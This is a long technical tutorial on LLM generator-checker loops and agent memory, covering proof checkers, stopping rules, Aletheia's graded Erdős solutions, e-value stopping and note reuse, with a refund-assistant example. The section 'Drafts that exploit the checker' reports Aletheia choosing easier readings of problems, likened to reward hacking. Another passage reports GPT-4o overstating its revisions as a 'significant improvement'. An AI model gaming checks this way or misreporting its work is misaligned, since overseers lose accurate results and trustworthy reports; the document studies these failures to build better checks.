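A checker that uses outside tools can bring in evidence that the model doesn't have. A calculator, for instance, can show that a total is wrong even if the model would have missed the error. CRITIC (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this kind of checker. Nie and colleagues note that it adds tool feedback to a critique loop like that of *Self-Refine*.

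The strictest tools of this kind are proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language whose checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Even a strict tool is no safeguard if the model can ignore its result. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to Lean while it wrote proofs. They also kept a separate verifier that runs Lean again at the end, because the writing model sometimes ran out of steps or stopped early while errors remained.

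Lean also accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof and issues only a warning, so the verifier has to look for it as well as for errors. Even a valid formal proof may establish something other than what its author meant. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI's September 2026 result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

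### What models do with exact feedback

Even with a perfect checker, the model still has to fix the faults. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone, using programs that correctly report every remaining fault. The three types of task were to write a text of an exact length that keeps certain phrases, to place given words in given positions, and to write a set number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or meeting length limits. Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases of each type, with up to eight revisions per case.

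Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0 per cent. Size predicted success poorly among the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8 per cent of cases, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, succeeded in 56.0 per cent.

When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts, Llama finished between 42.5 and 77.1 points ahead, so better first drafts don't explain these differences. Some models barely reacted to the feedback. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the draft's length unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

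Depending on the task, between 78.7 and 90.2 per cent of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. When a draft repeated, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt. This raised the rate at which GLM-4 9B escaped the repetition by 49.2 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 5.0 points, to 8.3 per cent.

These results are reassuring about mechanical faults for a team using one of the strongest models. A team using a small local model should test whether the model acts on reports at all before paying for a better checker. In either case, if a program already has the correct value, such as the refund amount, it should insert that value instead of asking the model for a revision.

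Developers can also train models to revise. SCoRe (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach self-correction over several turns. But *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that refinements from ReVISE, which trains a model to verify its own work, made the output worse under some conditions.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, used no explicit checker. Their model reasons for a while, summarises its progress, discards the original reasoning and continues from the summary. After reinforcement learning on this routine, a model with 4 billion weights scored 40 per cent on a mathematics competition with a budget of 16,000 tokens and nearly 70 per cent with 512,000. They also found that the routine made better use of a large budget than loops of self-verification or self-refinement.

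### Which refund checks a program can do

Much of the refund policy consists of conditions that a program can test:

| A program can check | A model or a person has to judge |
|---|---|
| How many days passed between delivery and request | Whether the customer's account describes a fault |
| Whether the item was on clearance | Whether the customer has used the item |
| Whether the customer attached a photograph | Whether the photograph shows the fault |
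| Whether the price is above £200 | Whether the message to the customer is clear and polite |
| Whether the refund equals the price paid | Whether the stated reason fits the customer's account |

Once a model or a person has decided whether the item is unused and whether it is faulty, a short function can apply the rules:

```
function expected(order, unused, faulty):
    days   = order.request_date - order.delivery_date
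    rule_1 = unused and days <= 30 and not order.clearance
    rule_2 = faulty and days <= 90
    if not rule_1 and not rule_2:      return "refuse"
    if not rule_1 and not order.photo: return "ask"
    if order.price > 200:              return "staff"
    return "approve"
```

For the kettle, `unused` is false, `faulty` is true, 41 days have passed and there is a photograph, so the function returns "approve". The answer in the first draft was "refuse", and the program would catch the mismatch every time, without calling the CHECK prompt.

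The result depends on the two judgements. If a model decides that a leak is not a fault, the function returns "refuse" and confirms the wrong draft. The shop should get these judgements from a separate call that sees the customer's message and photograph but not the draft, so that the draft can't influence them. That call also needs to be able to return "unclear" when the message doesn't settle a point, so that the program can ask the customer.

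Somebody also has to check that the function matches the policy. Under rule 4, staff decide on "any refund above £200". The function sends them only those requests that qualify under another rule, and refuses the rest automatically. If the shop wants staff to decide on those too, the function has to check the price before it applies the other rules.

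## Deciding when to stop revising

The refund code stops after the first "no issue" report or after three checks. A clean report shows only that one search found no fault, and a careless search can miss faults in almost any draft. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues write of the reviewing agents in their mathematics system, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), that a clean record may just mean the tests were weak.

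### How much a clean report is worth

The chance that a draft is correct once a checker has passed it depends on the checker's error rates and on how many drafts were correct to begin with. Suppose a checker passes half of the wrong drafts and rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones. If 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, it passes 810 correct drafts and 50 wrong ones, so 5.8 per cent of the drafts it passes are wrong. If only 100 are correct, it passes 90 correct drafts and 450 wrong ones, so 83 per cent are wrong.

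A loop also gives every rejected draft another chance. This table continues the first example through the refund code's three checks, assuming that revision neither repairs nor spoils anything:

| Check | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Share of accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 810 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Second | 81 | 25 | 24% |
| Third | 8 | 12.5 | 61% |

A wrong draft has a 50 per cent chance of passing a single check, but an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least one of three (1 − 0.5³). Revision that repairs drafts lowers the risk. If it fixed half of the wrong drafts it received and spoiled no right ones, 11 per cent of the drafts accepted in the second round and 16 per cent of those accepted in the third would be wrong. Late acceptances would still be riskier than early ones, so the program should record the round in which each draft passed.

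### Six stopping rules

| Rule | What it helps with | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One clean report | Keeps the number of calls low | Accepts anything the checker misses on one reading |
| Several clean reports in a row | Catches faults the checker notices only sometimes | Misses faults it never notices, and rejects more right drafts |
| Score threshold | Lets the builder trade missed faults against false alarms | Needs marked examples, and revision may raise the score without improving the draft |
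| No further change | Avoids paying for revisions that do nothing | A stable draft can be wrong, and some drafts never become stable |
| Fixed limit | Caps the cost | Gives no information about the last draft |
| Handing over to a person | Can catch errors that the writer and checker share | Costs time, and people disagree |

Builders usually combine several stopping rules. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025), one GPT-5 agent writes proofs and another checks them until the checker accepts a proof or the loop reaches its limit. The first agent then translates an accepted proof into Lean. A person compares the assumptions and conclusion of the two versions, and Lean verifies the steps.

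Their abstract claims solutions to five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures. A notice above it, dated November 2025, warns readers not to assume yet that any of the proofs are correct, because translation and human checking were taking much longer than expected.

### Waiting for the draft to settle

A loop that stops only when the model reports "no issue" will always run to its limit if the critique prompt requires the model to find flaws. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes such a prompt, which asks for exactly three flaws in every draft so that the model can't return an empty critique. This works there because the program revises once and stops.

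Models can also keep revising without such a demand. In an experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and one run went through 101 revisions. The instructions settled at 200 to 300 words, but their vocabulary kept changing. The typical Jaccard similarity between consecutive versions (the items they share, divided by all the distinct items in either) was 0.43 to 0.55. GPT-4o claimed a "significant improvement" for one revision that mostly swapped adjectives and section labels. It had no way to detect that its changes weren't improving its behaviour, and a rule to stop when consecutive versions were identical would not have helped.

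A draft can also settle on a wrong answer. *Toward Epistemic Stability* dropped similarity between successive answers as a stopping signal because two similar answers can share the same omission. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Feedback Friction*, in which models kept wrong answers even after targeted critiques from a source with access to the right ones. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes repeated revision as a drift towards text the model prefers. If that is right, a draft that has stopped changing is evidence of what the model prefers, not of the draft's accuracy. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds of revision while the wording improves.

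Other loops alternate between versions. *iFlip* (2026) tests a method that edits a text until a classifier changes its label. In one example without early stopping, a revision produced the intended label, "contradiction", and later revisions changed it back to "neutral". This is one case, but Jiang and colleagues found that most of their failed runs repeated earlier drafts exactly.

A program can detect when a revision returns to an earlier decision by comparing each new decision with the previous ones, which takes little computation. If the refund assistant goes from "refuse" to "approve" and back, the shop should pass the request to a member of staff, since another round is unlikely to settle it. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a remedy that takes more computation. In its experiments, further rounds continued to correct answers while spoiling few, but individual corrections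 were noisy. Taking a majority vote over several separately revised answers helped suppress isolated mistakes.

### Several clean reports in a row

Huang and Yang's olympiad process required a draft to pass its check five times, and the search by Shao and colleagues could stop early only when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. If the checks are independent, a wrong draft that passes one check half the time passes five in a row about 3.1 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).

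As with the 100 parallel olympiad runs, that small chance accumulates if the program tries many drafts. If a wrong draft passes one check with probability *q*, and the rule requires *k* passes, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong drafts gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*ᵏ)ⁿ

For 30 wrong drafts and five checks, this is about 61 per cent. The rule also rejects some correct drafts. If each check wrongly flags a correct draft 10 per cent of the time, the draft passes all five only 59 per cent of the time. With 64 checks, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would cut its chance of passing to 53 per cent.

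The independence assumption is doubtful, because a checker that misses a fault once will often miss it again. In each row of the next table, the average wrong draft passes a single check half the time:

| How the checker treats wrong drafts | Passes five checks | At least one of 30 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passes each one 50% of the time, independently | 3.1% | 61% |
| Passes a subtle fifth of them 90% of the time and the rest 40% | 12.6% | 98% |
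| Always passes half of them and never passes the rest | 50% | Almost 100% |

In the last row, five checks achieve no more than one check does. Correlation also means that repeated checks reject fewer correct drafts than independent checks would. If the checker always objects to the same 10 per cent of correct drafts, the other 90 per cent pass however many times it checks them.

The right-hand column assumes that the 30 drafts have unrelated faults. If they all answer the same question and their faults are equally subtle, the figure in the middle row falls to 41 per cent. But in the fifth of cases where every draft's faults are subtle, a wrong draft will almost certainly get through.

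A builder can measure this by running the check five times on each of a batch of drafts known to be wrong. If the fraction that passes all five times is far above *q*⁵, a different kind of checker will probably help more than a sixth run of the same one.

### What experts found in accepted proofs

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, shows what a checker can let through when right answers are rare. Its three parts write, check and revise a solution until the checker approves it or the attempts reach a limit, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). In December 2025, the team ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how human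 mathematicians graded them:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 12 |

Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 68.5 per cent were flawed and only 13 (6.5 per cent) answered the intended question. Nine of those 13 were already in the literature.

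The checker was still useful, cutting 700 problems to 212. If none of the solutions it held back was valid, Aletheia had no valid solution for about 625 problems and returned a flawed one for 137 of them, or 22 per cent. Valid solutions were so rare that, at this rate, flawed ones outnumbered them by more than two to one. The same rate might be tolerable for a team whose first drafts are mostly right.

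Aletheia did much better on other problems. On the 30 advanced olympiad problems that Luong and colleagues used, a later version returned 29 solutions, which experts scored at 96 per cent. It answered fewer than 60 per cent of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were correct. The Erdős run used a weaker model, so the difficulty of the problems explains only part of the gap.

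The team added a second check for FirstProof, a set of ten research questions released in February 2026. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia and had Gemini 3 Deep Think review the solutions using a separate prompt. This check rejected one solution and revised two. Expert majorities accepted nine of the 12 that remained. Of the other three, one misread the question, one was an inadequate proof, and one had a critical flaw that remained after the second check revised it. The second check used a model closely related to the first check's, so the two may have shared some weaknesses.

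Human experts can still disagree about whether to accept a solution. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original solution to Erdős problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step was not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it. On one FirstProof problem, five of seven experts accepted the solution. The seven largely agreed about the mathematics, but not about how much detail a publishable proof needs.

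Human checking can also become a bottleneck. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, about half of them unverified.

### Drafts that exploit the checker

Unlike the flawed proofs, the 50 valid proofs of unintended statements would rightly pass a checker that examined only the reasoning. Feng and colleagues observe that Aletheia tends to read an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer, and compare this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* attributes most of the misreadings to the fact that nobody had told Aletheia the database's conventions for technical terms. Both explanations may be partly right. Whatever the cause, the loop favours misreadings that make the problem easier, because an easier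 problem is more likely to yield a proof that passes.

A refund draft could similarly pass the CHECK prompt without deciding anything. A revision that says "We are looking into your request" breaks no rule and contradicts no fact, so the checker may report no issue. The first-line verdict already suggested for catching unreadable drafts would block this case too. Other evasions will need their own tests, so staff should read a sample of accepted drafts, especially those that passed only after several revisions.

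### Setting a limit on false acceptances

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, offer a stopping rule that doesn't assume independent checks. It requires a checker that returns a score, and a record of past runs in which a slower, more trusted judge has marked every draft right or wrong. The builder chooses a target α for the false discovery rate, which is the average, over runs, of

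(wrong drafts accepted) / (all drafts accepted)

A run that accepts no draft contributes zero to the false discovery rate. If the loop stops at the first draft it accepts, this rate is the probability that a run accepts a wrong draft.

The program converts each draft's recent scores into an evidence value, or e-value. This is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the draft is wrong. A wrong draft can therefore reach 20 at most 5 per cent of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. To compute it, the program first uses the past runs to estimate L, the number of times more probable such scores are for a right draft than for a wrong one. It then compares the new draft with *m* wrong drafts from the same round of past runs:

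E = (*m* + 1) × L_new / (L_new + L₁ + … + L_m)

Hegazy and colleagues explain this as a bet. Someone hides the new draft among the *m* wrong ones, and a gambler spreads one pound over all of them in proportion to L. The gambler gets back *m* + 1 times the stake on the new draft. If that draft is also wrong, nothing systematically sets it apart, so the average return is at most one pound. A poor estimate of L weakens the evidence but doesn't invalidate it. With invented numbers, if 99 past wrong drafts have L values totalling 60 and the new draft's L is 20, then E = 100 × 20 / 80 = 25.

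The rule spreads the target over the rounds like a budget. Round *t* receives a share γ_t, and the shares add up to 1. A loop that needs one draft accepts the first whose evidence satisfies

E ≥ 1 / (α × γ_t)

With a 10 per cent target and 30 equal rounds, the threshold is 300. E is always below *m* + 1, so a draft can pass only if there are at least 300 past wrong drafts for that round. If the builder wants several drafts and *k* of them qualify together, each needs only 1/*k* of the usual evidence.

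This is often too strict, so Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to loosen it. They replay those runs with the budget multiplied by various factors and choose the largest factor that their calibration method can certify for a new run. They developed this method because standard calibration assumes that a looser setting never lowers the error. Here it can, since accepting an extra draft that is right reduces the share of accepted drafts that are wrong.

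Hegazy and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulation in which the checker gradually shifts its reward from the correct answer to a neighbouring one over 50 rounds, so proposals can keep earning high scores while they move towards a wrong answer. With a target error of 10 per cent, the average error was 8.2 per cent. Because they built the shift into the simulation, it tests the stopping rule but does not show how often real drafts exploit a checker.

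Their second test concerns protein design. A generator proposes backbone structures that must hold a given functional fragment in place. Another model suggests amino-acid sequences for each structure, and ESMFold, a fast program, predicts how they would fold. The loop scores the match, builds half of the next round's candidates from the best design and continues for 30 rounds. AlphaFold 3, a slower predictor, labels the designs afterwards. The ESMFold-based score rose quickly, then levelled off. Hegazy and colleagues warn that later rounds may favour designs that suit ESMFold rather than AlphaFold 3.

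They ran 300 labelled trajectories for each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. To test each trajectory, they used 199 others as evidence and the remaining 100 for calibration. They plot the results but do not state error rates in the text. The error rose as they relaxed the target from 5 to 20 per cent, and changed little whether the loop sought one, five or ten designs. The loop produced more designs when the target was higher or when they requested more. A design counts as "correct" here if AlphaFold 3, itself a model, predicts that it will fold properly, whether or not a laboratory has made it.

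The guarantee holds even when drafts within a run depend strongly on each other, but past and new runs must come from the same distribution. A new refund policy, a different model or a seasonal change in customers' requests could break that condition. The guarantee applies to the average over many runs, not to each accepted draft, and it depends on the labels being accurate.

For a shop with three rounds and a target of 5 per cent, the unadjusted threshold is 60, which requires at least 60 past wrong drafts in every round. A plain "no issue" report is weak evidence that a draft is right. With the error rates assumed earlier, a right draft is only 1.8 times as likely as a wrong one to get that report, and about 19 times as likely to get five independent ones. Calibration could lower the threshold, partly because most of the shop's drafts are right.

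Few shops will have enough marked decisions to use this method. A simpler option, without the guarantee, is for staff to mark a sample of the decisions accepted in each round and work out what share are wrong. If that share is too high in the third round, the program should stop after the second and hand any request that still has no accepted decision to a person.

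## Writing and reusing the model's own notes

Lines 7 and 8 of the refund code save a note after each accepted draft, so that one request can influence how the model handles the next. Wrappers also use notes inside a single long task, to hold the model's progress. The two uses call for different choices:

| | Notes within one task | Notes kept across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers writing | The model finishes a step, or the context window is nearly full | A task ends, a user states a preference, or a clean-up job runs |
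| What the model writes | Intermediate results, plans, dead ends, a summary of earlier text | Facts, preferences, lessons, procedures |
| Where the program stores it | In the context window or a temporary file | In permanent files or a database |
| How the program selects it | It usually loads everything | It loads everything, or searches for notes that match the request |
| When the program deletes it | When the task ends | When the note is out of date, contradicted or a duplicate, or when newer notes take its place |

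### Notes within one task

In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) let a model pause while reading to write down an inference. If a text states that Alice has the box and that Alice is at the park, the model can add "The box is at the park" and continue reading with that note in its context. If the text later mentions that the key is in the box, the model needs only one more step to locate the key.

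They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to write such notes. One task was to track the values of variables through a list of 101 to 200 program statements, longer than any it had trained on. It was right 85.0 per cent of the time with notes and 24.4 per cent without. A version that wrote out its reasoning only after reading the whole program was right 11.6 per cent of the time, partly because it had to copy out the program and work out where each value belonged. The training changed the model's weights, and current models reason far better than GPT-2, so these figures mainly illustrate the benefit of recording a result as soon as it is available.

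Notes become essential when the context window fills up. With compaction, the program starts a new window that contains only the original task and the model's notes. Context folding also keeps whatever came after the latest note. Either way, the model loses any earlier finding it didn't write down.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, tested this with questions about whole books, some as long as 2.5 million tokens. Their agents could search the book, read passages and write a note at any time. The agent they trained never had more than 20,000 tokens in view. They compared these agents with models that received the book directly:

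| Model | Book in the context window | Agent that can write notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.7% ($2,577) | 13.1% ($2,606) |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.3% ($1,270) | 69.3% ($448) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.9% ($11) | 36.9% ($37) |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write notes | – | 67.8% ($48) |

The costs are for all 4,708 questions, but Zhang, Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on only a sample and extrapolated its cost from that. Qwen3-8B could fit only the first part of most books into its context window.

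GPT-5.5 never used the note tool in a test on 337 questions, although the instructions described it. Its score of 13.1 per cent overstates the harm from not taking notes, because only 21.4 per cent of its runs ended with an answer in the required format. After a correction for format it scored 57.1 per cent, about the same as with the book in its context window. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3 per cent although few of its runs had notes that met the researchers' rules on timing and repetition, so an agent can do well on these questions without good notes. However, folding raised the trained model's accuracy from 58.6 to 66.9 per cent by letting it continue after its context window was full.

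Most builders can't train the model, but their wrapper can prompt it to summarise whenever the text in the context window passes a certain length, rather than relying on it to use a note tool. If a refund request leads to a long conversation, the program should copy the policy and the order record into the new window unchanged and have the model summarise only the conversation. A summary that changed "41 days" to "several weeks" would make the 30-day rule impossible to apply.

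### Lessons written after a failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses notes to carry experience from one attempt at a task to the next. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what it should have done differently. The program adds this note to the prompt for the next attempt.

One test used AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent wrote a lesson when it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or taken more than 30 actions. The program kept only the last three lessons. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, while an agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

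In a second test, on 100 questions that each required several facts, Shinn and colleagues gave one version of the agent the full record of its last attempt and another version the same record plus a written lesson. The version with the lesson was 8 percentage points more accurate. However, the program checked each answer against the correct one and told the agent if it had failed, and a shop has no such answer key for a new request. The lessons also helped the agent retry the same question, which is easier than helping it with a different one.

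The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) also keeps at most three lessons and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. This rule is simple and keeps the prompt short, but it discards lessons regardless of how useful they are.

### Ranking memories by recency, importance and relevance

A system that keeps hundreds of notes needs a way to choose among them. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) introduced a ranking for 25 simulated characters in a small town. The program logged everything each character observed and scored every entry whenever the character had to act:

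score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in just under six days. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when it stores the entry. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 across all entries. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* were all 1.

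According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. Equal weights may suit a character in a simulated town, but they can go wrong in a shop. Here are three invented notes, scored for the request about the leaking kettle:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A courier strike is delaying deliveries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
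| Check the rule for faulty items before refusing a late request | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Customers often mistype their order numbers | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the program loaded only the highest-scoring note, the model would get the note about the strike and not the one about the faulty-item rule. The shop could give relevance more weight, or require a minimum relevance before the other two scores count.

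*Generative Agents* also shows the limits of both raw records and summaries. Asked what she was passionate about, the café owner Isabella gave a vague answer about event projects and cleanliness when the model used a summary of all her experiences. She gave a more specific answer, about making people feel welcome, when it used a few relevant entries instead. But when another character, Klaus, was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, the model used raw entries and he chose a neighbour he often passed but barely knew. The program therefore had the model write "reflections", general conclusions drawn from several entries, whenever the total importance rating of recent events exceeded 150. Given a reflection about his passion for research, Klaus chose a fellow researcher. It makes sense to keep the records as well as the conclusions, so that anyone can check what a conclusion was based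 on.

### What current products do

Many current products keep notes in ordinary text files. Coding agents load files such as CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions and facts about a project. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes memory tools that let a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. Anthropic sells a similar feature for agents that run on its servers. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who says the feature made document checks 30 per cent faster, but that figure does not come from a controlled comparison.

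Agents add to these stores a little at a time, so duplicates and contradictions build up. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a clean-up job, still a research preview, that reads a store together with up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights. It never changes the old store, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

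Preferring the latest value works well for a customer's address, which changes over time, but it is riskier for lessons because the latest one may be wrong.

### Adding to notes or rewriting them

A clean-up that rewrites everything can also lose good material. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated applications such as email, payments and shopping. They used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites its whole set of notes after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes filled 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without notes.

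Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. Their system, ACE, avoids it by storing each lesson as a separate item with an identifier and two counters, which record how often the model marked the item as helpful or harmful. One model call carries out the task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third turns those lessons into new items. Ordinary code then adds the new items to the store, so no single model call can erase the existing ones. The code also removes near-duplicates by comparing the items' vectors.

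On AppWorld's normal test tasks, ACE completed 76.2 per cent with the separate items and 67.3 per cent without them. Its longer prompts used about 366,000 input tokens per task, more than twice as many as the agent without notes, though providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

ACE also depends on reliable feedback. AppWorld provides some automatically, because code either runs or fails. One of the finance tests, in which the model assigns each figure in company reports to one of 139 categories, provides none. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7 per cent on that test without notes. When ACE updated its notes after every question, the score rose to 76.7 per cent if it could see the correct answers and fell to 67.3 per cent if it couldn't. On another finance test, ACE gained 11 points even without the answers, so updating notes without feedback doesn't always do harm. The refund assistant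 gets no feedback unless staff review its decisions or customers appeal against them.

### How many notes to load

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (November 2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM describe a system that is already part of the company's products. They had an agent attempt AppWorld's practice tasks, then asked the same model to write one to three short lessons about each run. They used AppWorld's own tests, not the model's judgement, to determine whether a run had succeeded. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 runs produced 290 lessons, 62 of them from failed runs.

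Many lessons were near-duplicates, so the program grouped similar ones and had the model merge two lessons only if following one amounted to following the other. Each resulting guideline has a support count, the number of lessons it came from. DeepSeek's 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, and 144 of those had a support count of one.

The team then tested each model on 168 new tasks. The agent received either all its guidelines or a smaller set. For gpt-oss-120b, the best smaller set combined guidelines with a support count of at least three with others from practice tasks that resembled the current one. This table gives the share of tasks completed, with the number of guidelines in brackets:

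| Model | No guidelines | All guidelines | A smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | – | 94.6% (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | 85.7% (47) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |

DeepSeek improved with every increase in the number of guidelines, while gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model on these tasks, did best with a small selection. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. They suggest that a long list of situational advice overwhelms a weak model, which fits the evidence that distracting passages lower accuracy. But each model wrote its own guidelines, so gpt-oss-120b may have had worse notes as well as more trouble using them. Giving it DeepSeek's guidelines would help to separate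 these two causes.

The evidence for this pattern also comes from few models and mostly single runs. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, because repeating an identical DeepSeek run changed the outcome of roughly 32 of the 168 tasks, though the total score barely changed. The gap between 51.2 and 55.4 per cent is seven tasks. They also chose the best selection using the same tasks on which they report results, which slightly favours it. When they ran ACE with gpt-oss-120b, it loaded its entire set of notes and still scored 54.8 per cent, though it had different instructions and used almost seven times as many tokens as the selection.

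Jayaram and colleagues have stronger evidence against compressing notes. When they first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, it condensed DeepSeek's lessons into 12 that read well but raised completion by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. They attribute the difference to the 144 one-off guidelines, which a summary tends to drop because each lesson came up only once. That explains only part of the difference, because the 47 guidelines based on more than one lesson already accounted for 5.9 of the 9.5 points, and the one-off guidelines added six tasks, which is barely more than noise.

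A later test supports the team's view better. GLM-5.3-Flash, running in IBM's own assistant CUGA, completed 87.8 per cent of the tasks without guidelines, 88.4 per cent with the 29 best-supported ones and 93.2 per cent with all 164. Each figure is the average of two runs, and both runs with the full set scored higher than both runs without guidelines.

The test closest to the refund assistant simulated customer service in a shop. With 12 guidelines, CUGA, this time running on GPT-4.1, averaged 55.8 per cent accuracy, up from 51.7 per cent. The share of tasks it got right in all three trials rose from 27.5 to 32.5 per cent. With only 40 test tasks, each gain amounts to about two tasks, which Jayaram and colleagues regard as noise.

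A team with 20 notes can load them all and compare the results with and without them. With a larger collection, it should store the notes uncompressed and try several selections of them with its own model. Token use matters too, since the full set of guidelines increased DeepSeek's by 78 per cent, while the set of 47 increased it by 27 per cent.

### How a wrong note repeats an error

A wrong note can do more harm than a wrong decision about one customer, because it can affect every request for which the program loads it. One of the best-supported guidelines in the IBM study made the agent fail a task it had passed without guidelines. Some AppWorld functions return long lists one page at a time, and the guideline was to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it took the first page of five items for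 the last and missed the rest.

Jayaram and colleagues corrected the guideline by hand, instructing the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. The guideline's high support count had not prevented the error, because the count measures how often runs lead to a lesson, not whether the lesson is correct.

A few bad notes among many good ones may do little damage to average accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this on the finance categories by having a model deliberately write harmful lessons. With one harmful update in five, accuracy was 76.1 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent with none. Accuracy fell below the 70.7 per cent the model achieved without notes only when every update was harmful. But an average can hide an error that affects the same kind of request every time, as the pagination guideline did.

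In a live system, a wrong note can also reinforce itself. The decisions it influences become past cases, from which the model may draw the same lesson again. If the ranking favours recently retrieved notes, each retrieval also makes the next one more likely. The refund code is vulnerable to this because it writes a note whenever the model's own check finds no issue. With the error rates assumed earlier, 5.8 per cent of drafts that pass the first check are wrong, and the code would write a note about each of them.

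After the kettle case, the model might write this bad note:

```
The return period for kettles is 90 days.
```

The note is false, though it sounds like a fair summary. An unused kettle still has 30 days under rule 1, and the 90 days apply only to faulty items with a photograph. The assistant could follow the note and refund an unused kettle on day 60. The note also lacks a source, so staff who noticed the error would have trouble tracing it.

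A better note sends the model back to the policy:

```
When:    The customer reports a fault, and the draft refuses the
         refund because more than 30 days have passed.
Do:      Read rule 2 and check all of its conditions before deciding.
Reason:  The first draft for request 1182 applied rule 1 to a
         leaking kettle.
Source:  Request 1182. A member of staff confirmed the refund.
Expires: When the shop changes rule 1 or rule 2.
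```

This note doesn't repeat the 90-day limit, so it can't contain the wrong limit. The first line restricts the note to the situation it came from, since even an accurate note can mislead when the model applies it too widely. The last line lets the program set the note aside when the policy changes.

### Testing a note before keeping it

The easiest safeguard is to write notes only about decisions that staff have confirmed. A person, or a separate model call that sees only the policy and the note, can then check whether the two contradict each other. This check would catch the false statement about kettles, but it might not have caught the pagination guideline, which was wrong only because of what the agent assumed about the page limit.

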